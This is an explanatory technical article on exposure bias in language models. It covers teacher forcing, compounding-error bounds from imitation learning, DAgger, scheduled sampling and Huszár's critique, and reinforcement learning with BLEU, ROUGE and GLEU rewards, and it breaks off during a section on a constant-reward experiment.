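# Training language models only on correct text, and adversarial or reinforcement learning as a remedy for their generation errors

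## How language models are trained to predict and then made to write

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of each possible next piece. Developers train it on text that people wrote. To make the trained model write, another program picks one of the probable next pieces, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. From the second step on, the model is continuing text that it partly wrote itself, including any mistakes it made.

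Some machine learning researchers argue that training only on human text does not prepare a model for its own errors, so a small slip leads to larger ones and the text drifts, repeats itself or builds on a falsehood. They recommend further training in which the model writes and something else judges the result. In reinforcement learning the judgment is a score, and in adversarial training it comes from a second model that tries to tell machine text from human text. Researchers have disputed for more than a decade whether this is a problem and whether the further training fixes it. Most of the dispute is about which beginnings of texts the model trains on, and who or what determines how to continue from them.

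### Predicting the next token

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. A vocabulary usually has between ten thousand and a hundred thousand tokens, according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026). From the text so far, called the prefix, the model computes one number for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The result is the next-token distribution, in which every token has a probability above zero and the probabilities sum to one.

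A model that only predicts next tokens also assigns a probability to every whole text, by the chain rule of probability:

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

The rule is an identity and involves no approximation. Maximum-likelihood training adjusts the model's parameters, written θ, so that the training texts get the highest possible probability. In practice developers minimize the negative logarithm of that probability, which turns the product into a sum with one term per token:

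$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\theta(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

The chain rule splits up the probability of the reference text, so in every term of the loss, the prefix to the right of the bar is a piece of the reference text. This keeps the model's own mistakes out of training without anyone having to decide to exclude them. Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, argues against critics of the method that reference prefixes follow directly from maximum likelihood and the chain rule, and that generated prefixes have no place in training as long as likelihood is the only criterion. Training on reference prefixes alone is usually called teacher forcing, which later authors credit to Williams and Zipser (1989), in *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks*.

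Teacher forcing is also very efficient, because all the prefixes exist before training starts and the computer can process them together. Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, describe how the Transformer, the network design behind most current language models, outputs a next-token distribution at every position of a text in one pass. A mask blocks each position from drawing on later ones, so no prediction can use the token it is predicting. A text of 4,096 tokens supplies about 4,096 training examples per pass. Most of this advantage is lost when the model writes its own prefixes, because it cannot compute token 500 until token 499 has been chosen.

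The following example of the procedure uses made-up probabilities and the reference text "Spiders have eight legs and are arachnids". For simplicity, each word is one token and the first word is given.

| Prefix | Reference token | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiders | have | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Spiders have | eight | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Spiders have eight | legs | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Spiders have eight legs | and | 0.25 | 1.39 |
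| Spiders have eight legs and | are | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| Spiders have eight legs and are | arachnids | 0.60 | 0.51 |

The losses add up to 3.84. Suppose that after "Spiders have" the model gives "six" a probability of 0.12. Training on this sentence raises the probability of "eight" and so tends to lower that of "six". But the training computes nothing for the prefix "Spiders have six", because the sentence does not contain it.

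Perplexity, the standard measure of a trained model, has the same limitation. It is the exponential of the average loss per token on text held back from training. Here the average loss is 0.64 and the perplexity is about 1.9, so the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally probable tokens. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, object that perplexity captures only the average error per step and misses any buildup of errors during generation. This follows from the definition, regardless of their experiments, because every prefix in the calculation comes from the reference text.

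### Writing one token at a time

To generate text, a decoding method chooses tokens using the model's next-token distributions. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, which may not lead to the most probable text overall. Beam search keeps several partial texts (usually two to five, according to Xiao and Zhu), extends each by every possible token, and keeps the most probable results. It suits translation, where the input largely determines the output. In open-ended writing, both methods tend to produce bland, repetitive text.

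The alternative is to draw the next token at random according to the model's probabilities. Aboulalaâ compares this to throwing a dart at a line cut into pieces whose lengths are the tokens' probabilities. A token with probability 0.45 is then chosen 45 percent of the time, whereas greedy decoding would choose it every time if it were the most probable. Plain sampling has the advantage that, by the chain rule, the finished text is an exact draw from the model's distribution over whole texts.

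The trouble is that this distribution is not quite the human one. Maximum-likelihood training is equivalent to minimizing a KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

With natural logarithms, the measure is in nats. It depends on the order of its arguments, which here are P, the training text, and Q, the model. In this order, the penalty is severe where the model gives almost no probability to something people write, and mild where it gives a little probability to things nobody writes. The model is also normally misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters exactly reproduces the distribution of human text. This leaves a long tail of implausible tokens, which together hold 3 percent of the probability at each step in Aboulalaâ's illustration.

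Several adjustments reduce the chance of drawing an improbable token. Temperature divides the numbers that enter the softmax by a constant T; a value below one favors the tokens that were already probable. With T at 0.5, the odds of "eight" against "six" in the spider example go from about 7 to 1 to about 44 to 1. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold such as 0.9. Both truncation methods remove nonsense but can keep a plausible mistake. With a top-p threshold of 0.9, the set in the example is "eight" and "six", which have a combined probability of 0.92, so the wrong number remains and its probability rises slightly, to 0.13.

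Suppose the model draws "six", making the prefix "Spiders have six", and then draws "legs", "and" and "are". At the last step of training, the model gave "arachnids" a probability of 0.60. After "Spiders have six legs and are", it might give "insects" 0.70 and "arachnids" 0.10, so even greedy decoding would now write "insects". In a sense this is a good prediction, because when people write that an animal has six legs, it is usually an insect. But the sentence now has two errors instead of one, and the reference text contained no example of what to write after the first mistake.

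The probabilities of all continuations also sum to one after any prefix, so their total cannot fall when something has gone wrong. Ou (2022), in *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing*, illustrates this with a tiny model trained on three sentences: "Tom likes tea", "John likes tea" and the ungrammatical "Alice like tea". The model predicts each word from the previous word only. It gives "tea" a probability of one after both "likes" and "like", and it rates "Tom like tea" exactly as highly as "Alice likes tea". Ou treats this as a defect in the form of the model, separate from any defect in the choice of training prefixes.

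### Three claims in one argument

The case against teacher forcing usually arrives as a single thought, but it contains three claims that can be true or false separately.

1. The prefixes used in training are free of the model's own errors.
2. As a result, the model does worse after it has made an error.
3. Training the model on its own output, against a reward or a discriminator, cures this.

In teacher forcing, training prefixes lack the model's errors almost by definition. They can still contain human errors, such as "Alice like tea". Once developers add the model's own text to the training material, the prefixes contain the model's errors too.

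Whether this mismatch makes the model perform worse is an empirical question. "Exposure bias" commonly refers to both the mismatch between reference prefixes and self-written ones and the harm that people attribute to it, which has made the debate less clear. Schmidt complains that authors often use "teacher forcing" and "exposure bias" interchangeably, although teacher forcing would be the cause, if there is one, and exposure bias the symptom. The supposed harm is error accumulation, in which the error rate rises along a text because the prefix contains earlier errors. Arora and colleagues describe the suspected mechanism as a feedback loop in which a wrong token makes the prefix less familiar to the model, which makes further wrong tokens more likely. In the worst case, by a bound they borrow from research on imitation learning, total error grows with the square of the text's length. *Looking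 beyond the next token* (2025) still lists cascading errors among the pitfalls of teacher forcing.

A simple calculation often accompanies the claim. If each token has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is a little over 86 percent, as Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) work out in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. With Aboulalaâ's 3 percent tail, an implausible token somewhere in 500 is practically certain. The calculation shows that long texts will contain errors, but not that one error makes later ones more likely, because it assumes the error rate is the same from beginning to end. It therefore does not support Aboulalaâ's further, disputed claim that a single implausible token derails everything after it.

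Bachmann and Nagarajan describe a counterargument that they call the chain-rule defense. A perfect next-token predictor, sampled step by step, would produce text with exactly the distribution of human text. The prefixes it wrote would then be statistically indistinguishable from reference prefixes, so there would be no mismatch to cause harm. Real predictors are imperfect, so the defense does not settle the matter, but it does show that training on reference prefixes cannot be the whole problem. The size of the harm must depend on how inaccurate the model is and how it behaves on prefixes slightly outside the reference text. Bachmann and Nagarajan also point out that a model may predict well at each step and still make errors when it generates text, in which case a program that detects errors and backtracks could correct its output. Their own concern is instead that, on some tasks, teacher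 forcing fails to produce an accurate predictor in the first place.

The claim that training models on their own output remedies the problem needs separate evidence. Even if models do worse after making errors, such training might not help, and if it does improve the text, the reason might have nothing to do with exposure bias. Later sections describe the experiments on each of the three claims, and the results do not all support the same conclusion.

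### Training on the model's own output

In reinforcement learning terms, the language model is a policy, written π, that chooses an action (the next token) in a given state (the prefix). A reward R is a score for the finished text. It can come from a formula, a person, a learned model or a program that checks answers. The aim is to raise J, the average reward of the texts the policy produces.

A policy gradient method does this by sampling texts and making the better ones more probable. With N sampled texts y in response to a prompt x, and following the derivation in Xiao and Zhu, the direction in which to change the parameters is approximately

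$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\approx\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(R(y^{(i)})-b\bigr)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\bigl(y^{(i)}_t\mid x,\,y^{(i)}_{<t}\bigr)$$

The inner sum is the direction that makes text i more probable. The factor in front weights that direction, and it is positive when the reward exceeds the baseline b and negative when the reward is below it. Subtracting the baseline, which is often the average reward, makes the estimate less noisy. The method does not require the derivative of the reward, so any score can be used as the reward.

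Suppose the policy produces two texts, the correct sentence about spiders with a reward of 1 and the one ending in "insects" with a reward of 0, and the baseline is 0.5. The weights are then +0.5 and −0.5. The two updates cancel for "have", since it follows the same prefix in both texts. After "Spiders have", the updates correctly make "eight" more likely and "six" less likely. But they also make "legs" less likely after "Spiders have six", where it was a good continuation, because every token in a text gets the same weight. It takes many samples to correct this. If most samples get a reward of 0, the model has little to learn from, which is why, as Schmidt notes, reinforcement learning on text often needs a good deal of maximum-likelihood training first.

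The policy-gradient formula becomes the gradient of maximum-likelihood training when reference texts replace the samples and every weight is set to one. The two methods therefore differ only in where the prefixes come from and what feedback the model gets. In maximum-likelihood training, the prefixes come from the reference text, which also supplies the correct next token. In the policy gradient, the model generates the prefixes, and the only feedback is a number. Training on text that the current model wrote is called on-policy, and training on text from any other source is called off-policy.

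A discriminator, a model trained to tell reference text from generated text, can supply the reward without asking people or checking answers. Its score becomes the reward for the generator, the model that writes. Ou describes a closely related method, noise-contrastive estimation, in which a classifier learns to separate real data from samples of a known noise distribution. In adversarial training, the generator's own text replaces the noise, and the generator learns to produce text that the discriminator classifies as reference text. As the generator improves, the discriminator has to keep training too, so the reward keeps changing while the generator learns from it.

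## The argument from imitation learning and the first remedy, 2010 to 2015

The term "teacher forcing" is much older than the worry about it. Williams and Zipser used it in 1989 for recurrent networks, which take their own outputs as inputs at the next step. In a passage quoted in Machine Learning Mastery's *What is Teacher Forcing for Recurrent Neural Networks?*, they describe replacing a unit's actual output with the correct value, the "teacher signal", in later computation wherever a correct value exists. They presented this as an interesting technique already in frequent use. The best-known analysis of what can happen once the teacher signal stops came two decades later, from research on robots and video games.

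That research concerns imitation learning, in which a program learns to act from an expert's demonstrations. The simplest method, behavior cloning, records the action the expert takes in each state they encounter and trains a policy to predict the action from the state. Teacher forcing is a form of behavior cloning in which the expert is the author of the text.

Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, describes how cloning fails on a racing game. A computer records screenshots and steering angles while a person drives, and linear regression learns to predict the angle from the screenshot. The predictions are nearly as accurate on held-out screenshots as on the training ones, so the model is not overfitting. Yet the program fails three or four times per lap, and more data of the same kind does not help. A small steering error moves the kart away from the middle of the road, where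 the screen shows a view that the human driver hardly ever produced, and the next prediction is worse. Held-out accuracy does not reveal this problem because it tests the policy only in states that the expert reached, and perplexity would fail to reveal it for the same reason.

### How one error can become many

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the loss from cloning can grow with the square of the length of the task. Let ε be the probability that the cloned policy departs from the expert's choice, averaged over the states that the expert reaches. Let T be the number of steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. In the form that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the theorem, the expected total cost J of the policy π satisfies

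$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon$$

where π* is the expert.

One can see where the square comes from by summing over the time of the first error. Until that moment the policy has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is in familiar states and errs with probability ε (taken here to be the same at every step). The first error therefore falls on step t with a probability of at most ε. After it, the policy may be in a state that no demonstration contains, and training has put no limit on how badly it acts there. In the worst case it is wrong at step t and at every step that remains, which makes T − t + 1 errors:

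$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t+1)=\varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}\le\varepsilon T^2$$

For 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the worst-case sum is about 5 errors per run on average. About 90 percent of these runs contain no error, and the rest contain about 50 each. If the policy recovered immediately from every error, the average would be 0.1 (100 × 0.001). Doubling the length to 200 steps roughly quadruples the worst-case average, to 20, but only doubles the average with immediate recovery, to 0.2.

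The difference between 5 and 0.1 comes entirely from the assumption that the policy never recovers. Bagnell therefore advises reading T as an effective horizon, the length of time over which one mistake can propagate, rather than the actual number of decisions. If each error in the example spoiled only ten steps, the expected total would be about 1.

Some tasks do come close to the worst case. Ross and colleagues cite an example that Kääriäinen gave in 2006, in which a sequence predictor takes its own previous output as input. The expected number of errors is

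$$\frac{T}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon}+\frac{1}{2}$$

This is the count for a sequence of two possible symbols in which one slip makes every following symbol wrong until a second slip cancels it. When T is 100 and ε is 0.001, the count is 4.7.

The theorem's implications for written text are less clear. For a model that gets one token in a hundred wrong and writes 500 tokens, the bound is 0.01 × 500², or 2,500 errors, five times the number of tokens. The bound therefore allows for a collapse but does not show that one will occur. Experiments are needed to measure whether a language model recovers from a wrong word. Later theorems give conditions under which errors grow much more slowly with length.

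### DAgger: asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

The natural response is to let the learner make its mistakes during training and have the expert show how to continue from them. Bagnell first describes a version with a separate policy for every step. The computer learns the first decision from demonstrations, makes that decision itself, and then gives control to the teacher, whose next decision becomes training data for the second policy. Each policy trains on the kind of state it will meet, so errors do not compound. But a lap of the racing game contains about a thousand decisions, and training a separate policy for each is impractical.

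Ross and colleagues replaced this with DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which trains a single policy in rounds:

1. Record the expert at work, and train a first policy on the recorded states and actions.
2. Run that policy, and record the states it reaches, including those it reaches by mistake.
3. Have the expert name the right action for each of these states. The program stores the answers but does not carry them out.
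4. Train a new policy on all the data collected so far, and go back to step 2.

In an optional variant, the expert takes some of the actions during step 2, with a probability that shrinks each round. Early policies make many mistakes, so without this help the expert can waste time on states that later policies will never visit.

In the racing game, cloning did not improve with more laps, because the expert's laps all looked alike. After 15 rounds, with one lap of new data per round, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off the track. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped from a distance and never demonstrated how to get away from a wall. DAgger's early policies got stuck as well, but the expert then labeled those states, and later policies learned to get free.

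The guarantee for DAgger replaces T²ε with uTε, plus a constant. u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards, and ε is the error rate on states that the learners reached. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the cost grows in proportion to length. If a mistake cannot be corrected, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than the one for cloning. ε may also be larger than in the guarantee for cloning, because a single policy has to handle a wider range of states.

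Ross and colleagues also tried DAgger on a task closer to text, recognizing about 6,600 handwritten words one letter at a time. A classifier that judged each letter separately got 82 percent of letters right. A second classifier also received the previous letter, which was always correct during training, and reached 83.6 percent. DAgger trained this second classifier with its own previous guesses as input, which raised its accuracy to 85.5 percent. This required no extra labeling, because the correct label for each letter doesn't depend on what the program guessed for earlier ones.

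A corpus of ordinary text comes with no such expert who can say what should follow "Spiders have six". To run DAgger, a person would have to supply the next token for each prefix the model produced, in every round, across millions of texts. The right token is also not obvious. The person could finish the sentence as smoothly as possible or break off and correct the number, and a developer would have to decide which the model should learn.

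### Scheduled sampling

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, proposed a way to put the model's own tokens into the training prefixes without an expert. At each position of a reference text, the training program adds the reference token to the prefix with probability r. Otherwise it adds the model's prediction for that position, which can be a random draw or the most probable token. The loss at position t is always the negative log probability of the reference text's t-th token, even when the prefix differs from the reference text.

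An untrained model's predictions are close to random, so r starts high and falls as training proceeds. Bengio and colleagues suggest three schedules for its value at training step i, with constants that the developer chooses:

- **Linear:** r falls by a fixed amount per step until it reaches a chosen minimum.
- **Exponential:** r = kⁱ, with k below 1.
- **Inverse sigmoid:** r = k / (k + e^(i/k)), with k at least 1.

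With the inverse sigmoid and k at 1,000, r stays above 0.99 for the first 2,300 steps, falls to 0.5 near step 6,900 and drops below 0.01 around step 11,500. The method flips the coin separately for each token. Flipping once for a whole text gave much worse results, which Bengio and colleagues thought was probably because consecutive errors amplify one another early in training.

They tested the method on three tasks. In captioning, the model describes a photograph, and BLEU-4 and CIDEr measure how much its words overlap with captions people wrote. In parsing, it writes a sentence's grammatical structure as a string of symbols, and the F1 score measures agreement with the correct structure. In speech recognition, it assigns one of 180 sound labels to each short frame of a recording. The speech columns give the percentage of wrong labels, so lower is better.

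| Training prefixes | BLEU-4 | CIDEr | Parsing F1 | Speech errors, reference prefixes | Speech errors, own prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference only | 28.8 | 89.5 | 86.54 | 15.0 | 46.0 |
| Scheduled sampling | 30.6 | 92.1 | 88.08 | 34.3 | 34.5 |
| Model's own only | 11.2 | 49.7 | often invalid trees | 34.6 | 35.8 |

The speech results are the clearest evidence of a harmful mismatch. (The scheduled row shows the best of three schedules.) The model trained on reference prefixes got 15 percent of labels wrong when it received the correct previous label, and 46 percent when it had to use its own. Bengio and colleagues explain that the same label usually lasts for several frames, so a model that always receives the correct previous label learns to rely on it and neglects the sound. Training on its own labels forced the model to use the sound. The effect is strong, but they acknowledge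 that it depends on this repetition in the data, and that a system that predicted sounds directly, without the repetition, would not have the same problem.

The gains in captioning were smaller, though the method contributed to the entry that won the 2015 MSCOCO captioning challenge. Bengio and colleagues ran a control in which the replacement words came at random from the whole vocabulary. If the benefit came from practice with the model's own mistakes, random words should have helped little. But they raised CIDEr from 89.5 to 90.9, more than half of the full gain, and BLEU-4 from 28.8 to 29.2, less than a quarter of it. So part of the improvement may come from disturbing the prefix in any way, which discourages a model from relying on it too heavily. On parsing, which had only 40,000 training examples, Bengio and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the method reduced overfitting or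 the mismatch.

Scheduled sampling did not noticeably slow training in 2015, because recurrent networks already process text one token at a time. It is a poor fit for the Transformer, which with teacher forcing can process all the tokens of a training text in a single parallel pass. *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) points out that the original algorithm is inherently sequential, so using it means giving up that single pass.

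The original experiments also did not account for how changing the parameters would change the sampled tokens. *Differentiable Scheduled Sampling for Credit Assignment* (Goyal, 2017) used an approximation that lets the gradient take earlier decoding decisions into account. This method outperformed both ordinary training and plain scheduled sampling on translation and on finding names in text, but it left open whether the reference token was the right target.

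### Huszár's objection

Later in 2015, Huszár argued in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* that the objective behind scheduled sampling is improper. An objective is proper if the true distribution minimizes it, so that a flexible enough model with enough data will reproduce that distribution. Maximum likelihood has this property, but scheduled sampling lacks it because the prefix can contain words sampled from the model while the target still comes from the original text, so the target may not follow from the prefix.

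The problem can be seen in a language with only two texts, "AA" and "BB", each equally likely. Suppose that training keeps the reference token in half of the prefixes and uses the model's own token in the rest. Out of 1,000 training texts, about 500 keep their first letter. About 250 of those begin with A, and their target is always A. In the other 500, the model writes A as the first letter about 250 times, regardless of the reference text, so the target is A in about 125 of those cases and B in the other 125. In total, the model sees the prefix A about 500 times, followed by A about 375 times. Its best prediction after A is therefore A with probability 0.75, although in the true language A is always followed by A.

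In general, if the model has the first token's distribution right, Huszár's formula for two-token texts leads to this best prediction for the second token:

$$Q(x_2\mid x_1)=r\,P(x_2\mid x_1)+(1-r)\,P(x_2)$$

The first term is the true distribution. The second is the overall frequency of the token at that position, regardless of what came before. As r falls to zero, only the second term remains, and half the texts the model writes are "AB" or "BA", which never occur in the real data. In longer texts, the ideal model under pure sampling would use its memory only to count positions and would ignore the preceding words. Huszár grants that such a model may recover from mistakes more easily, because it ignores them.

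The example also shows that scheduled sampling would make a model worse even if its prefixes were faultless. A model that already knew the language perfectly would write A and B equally often as first letters, as people do, but scheduled sampling would train it to continue its own A with the B from somebody else's text.

Huszár could only speculate about why the method won a competition. He guessed that training stopped before the model reached the improper optimum, and that the schedule and other details of the set-up happened to lead to a better solution than maximum likelihood would have. The input probably matters too. A model that writes a story has only the preceding words, but when a model is given a photograph or a recording, both terms of the formula depend on that input. If the input leaves almost no doubt about the output, the two terms nearly coincide and the method does little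 damage. This fits the speech results, where Bengio and colleagues found that the model trained only on its own labels "effectively ignores its own predictions" and still did well, because it had the sound.

Huszár also offered a different diagnosis of the original trouble. The KL divergence that maximum likelihood minimizes is lenient toward a model that adds things people do not write, and those additions are what a reader who judges samples notices. Huszár therefore proposed the divergence in the opposite order as the ideal:

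$$D(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_x Q(x)\log\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}$$

The reversed divergence is large whenever the model writes something improbable in human text, but minimizing it may make the model omit whole kinds of text. Both divergences are zero only when the model is exactly right, so the choice between them matters when the model cannot match the human distribution. On Huszár's account, the training criterion causes the implausible texts, and changing the prefixes does not address that cause. Nobody can compute the reversed divergence directly, because it requires the probability of any given text under the human distribution. Huszár suggested adversarial training as an approximation, while admitting that it was unclear how to apply it to discrete data such as words.

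### Stale targets and fresh labels

Scheduled sampling and DAgger are similar in how they build prefixes. Both mix the learner's choices with the expert's and can reduce the expert's share on a schedule. Bengio and colleagues mention DAgger only in passing, among ideas related to an earlier method, and stress that their own method trains one model continuously instead of in batches. *a dagger by any other name* (2016), a blog post about the paper, describes it as work that needed doing but criticizes how little it discusses its relation to the existing literature.

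DAgger and scheduled sampling differ in the label, the word the model is trained to predict next. Suppose the reference text is again "Spiders have eight legs and are arachnids", and the model's second word is "usually". An expert asked to continue "Spiders usually" would say "have", but scheduled sampling trains the model to say "eight", because that is the third word of the reference. This target is stale, meaning that it was correct for the original prefix, which the model's word has changed. Stale targets are sometimes harmless. After "Spiders have six", for example, the reference word "legs" is still a good choice. They are wrong when the model's token moves later words to different positions or changes what should follow, and both can happen in many ways in open-ended writing. In the language of "AA" and "BB", a DAgger expert would answer A to every A, so the predicted probability of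 A after A would be 1.

Bengio and colleagues cite a 2012 parsing algorithm by Goldberg and Nivre that updates its training targets as it goes. It uses a "dynamic oracle", a rule that computes the best next step from whatever state the parser has reached. Such a rule is possible when the finished answer is fixed and the program can work out which parts are still missing.

*Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this remedy can help in document search. Its model gathers the passages needed to answer a question one at a time, adding the passages retrieved so far to each new query. The right target is always the first needed passage that is still missing, however many wrong ones the model has retrieved, so every state can be labeled correctly and automatically. The experiment compared training on correct histories with training in which half the histories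 came from the model's own searches, and tested both models on the same states. With a clean history, the model trained only on correct histories found a missing passage in 67 percent of cases, and the model trained on the mixture did so in 69 percent. Mixed training raised the rate from 25 to 36 percent after one wrong passage, and from 15 to 29 percent after two or more. The improvement therefore came almost entirely in states that followed an error, as the argument from imitation learning predicts.

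Qiu and colleagues also separated the effect of training on some mistakes from the effect of training on the model's own current mistakes. A model trained on correct histories found all the needed passages within its first five results for 44.6 percent of questions. Inserting wrong passages into the histories raised this to 47.9 percent, using the model's own histories from a single early collection raised it to 48.4, and collecting them anew in every round of training raised it to 50.5. Each figure comes from one training run, so the half-point difference between inserted and early mistakes means little. The inserted mistakes produced about half of the total gain, much as random words did in the captioning experiment, but here every target was correct. For free text, correct targets for a model's own mistakes became practical only when a stronger language model could act as the expert and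 supply the next token after any prefix, a method now called on-policy distillation.

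## Reinforcement learning on automatic scores, 2015 to 2021

A text corpus doesn't show how an expert would continue from a model's mistakes, but a program can score a finished text by comparing it with the reference. In late 2015, several groups began to train models on such scores. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) proposed one of these methods in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, which introduced the term "exposure bias". They criticized maximum-likelihood training for the mismatch between training and generation prefixes, and for judging one word at a time when researchers judge the output as a whole. They also objected that scheduled sampling keeps the reference's next word as the target even after the model's own words have changed the prefix.

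### Overlap with a reference as the reward

The usual score for translation is BLEU, which counts n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words. Let pₙ be the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference, c the length of the output and r the length of the reference. Then

$$\text{BLEU}=\min\left(1,\,e^{1-r/c}\right)\cdot(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

The factor in front penalizes outputs that are shorter than the reference. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100. ROUGE-2, a common score for summaries, is the share of the reference's two-word sequences that appear in the output.

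BLEU works poorly on single sentences. "Spiders have six legs and are insects" shares five of its seven words with the reference "Spiders have eight legs and are arachnids", but no run of four words, so its BLEU is zero. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) therefore uses a variant called GLEU as the reward. GLEU pools all runs of one to four words, then takes either the share of the output's runs that occur in the reference or the share of the reference's runs that occur in the output, whichever is lower. The false sentence gets 9/22, or 0.41. The true sentence "A spider is an arachnid with eight legs" gets 3/26, or 0.12. This kind of reward lets the model write its own prefixes during training, but the reference still determines what counts as a good continuation, and similarity to its wording can affect the score more than truth does.

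### MIXER

With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰ possible texts of ten words, and nearly all of them earn nothing. Ranzato and colleagues never got a policy gradient to converge from a random start. Their method, MIXER, starts from a competent model and hands over each text from its end:

1. Train the model by maximum likelihood.
2. Keep the reference prefix and the usual loss for all but the last two or three words of each text. Let the model write those words, and apply a policy gradient with the BLEU or ROUGE of the whole text as the reward.
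3. Hand over another two or three words and train again, until the model writes everything.

Early in this process the model's mistakes fall near the end of the text, where there is little left for them to spoil. Ranzato and colleagues compared the result with other training methods, using greedy decoding:

| Task | Score | Maximum likelihood | Scheduled sampling | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | ROUGE-2 | 13.01 | 12.18 | 16.22 |
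| German-English translation | BLEU | 17.74 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
| Captions | BLEU | 27.8 | 28.16 | 29.16 |

MIXER changes both the prefixes and the criterion, so these gains could come from either. In translation, scheduled sampling achieved four fifths of the gain without any reward, which suggests that the gain came mainly from the prefixes. But scheduled sampling made headlines worse, which suggests that the gain there came from the criterion. A headline model trained with MIXER on ROUGE also scored 5.80 on BLEU, below the 8.16 of maximum likelihood, while one trained on BLEU scored 9.32. A model that had become better at recovering from its mistakes should have improved on both scores. The BLEU-trained model did improve on both, with a ROUGE-2 of 15.1, so the benefit was not entirely specific to the score used in training.

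### Minimum risk training and the human raters

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, sampled many translations of each sentence and trained the model to shift probability toward the better ones. For a source sentence x with reference y*, the method minimizes

$$\tilde{\mathcal R}(\theta)=\sum_{y\in S}Q(y\mid x)\,\Delta(y,y^*),\qquad Q(y\mid x)=\frac{P_\theta(y\mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y'\in S}P_\theta(y'\mid x)^{\alpha}}$$

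S contains up to 100 sampled translations plus the reference, and Δ is the loss, here the negative of a smoothed sentence-level BLEU. Suppose three candidates have losses of −1.0, −0.5 and −0.3. If Q gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the risk is −0.50. Shifting the probabilities to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 lowers it to −0.83. The gradient has the same form as a policy gradient, with the average reward of the candidates as the baseline.

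The exponent α controls how much the model's probabilities affect the weight of each translation. Shen and colleagues got the best results with α set to 0.005, which gives a translation only 3.5 percent more weight than one a thousand times less probable. Minimum risk training beat maximum likelihood by 5.2 to 7.2 BLEU on Chinese-English test sets and by about 1.5 on English-French and English-German. They suggest that Chinese-English gained more because it had four reference translations per sentence and because the languages are less alike. Two people also compared 100 pairs of Chinese-English translations without knowing which model had produced which. They preferred the one from minimum risk training in about 54 percent of cases and the one from maximum likelihood in about 23 percent.

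Google's researchers also cited exposure to errors as a reason for using reinforcement learning. They refined their maximum-likelihood models with a mixture of the usual loss and a GLEU reward. On English-French, refinement raised the BLEU of a combination of eight models from 40.35 to 41.16. But on a scale from 0 to 6, raters gave the translations 4.46 before refinement and 4.44 after it, and gave human translations 4.82. On English-German, refinement slightly lowered the BLEU of single models.

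The raters judged only 500 sentences, and the difference in BLEU was small, so they could have missed a slight improvement. A better decoding rule could also have achieved part of the BLEU gain. On the English-French development set, refined models led by 1.7 BLEU with plain beam search but by only 0.8 when the decoder corrected for length and untranslated words. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* concludes that it is doubtful whether the method improves translations or only the metric, and Google's researchers left it out of their experiments on production data.

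The same problem was clearer in summarization. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017), training on ROUGE alone produced the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores but the least readable summaries. Adding the maximum-likelihood loss to the reward produced the most readable summaries in the comparison. Researchers have since used minimum risk training to analyze automatic metrics, as in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023), which trains translation systems on them.

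Word overlap can still be a useful reward for a much stronger model. *BLEUBERI* (2025) uses BLEU as the reward to train models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to follow instructions. On four benchmarks, these models did about as well as models trained on the reference answers or on the scores of a learned reward model.

### A constant reward

In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) tested whether the gains from reinforcement learning came from the reward. Their German-English model scored 30.31 BLEU after maximum-likelihood training. Policy-gradient training with a BLEU-based reward raised this to 30.73. When they instead gave every sampled token a constant reward of 1, the model reached 30.72.

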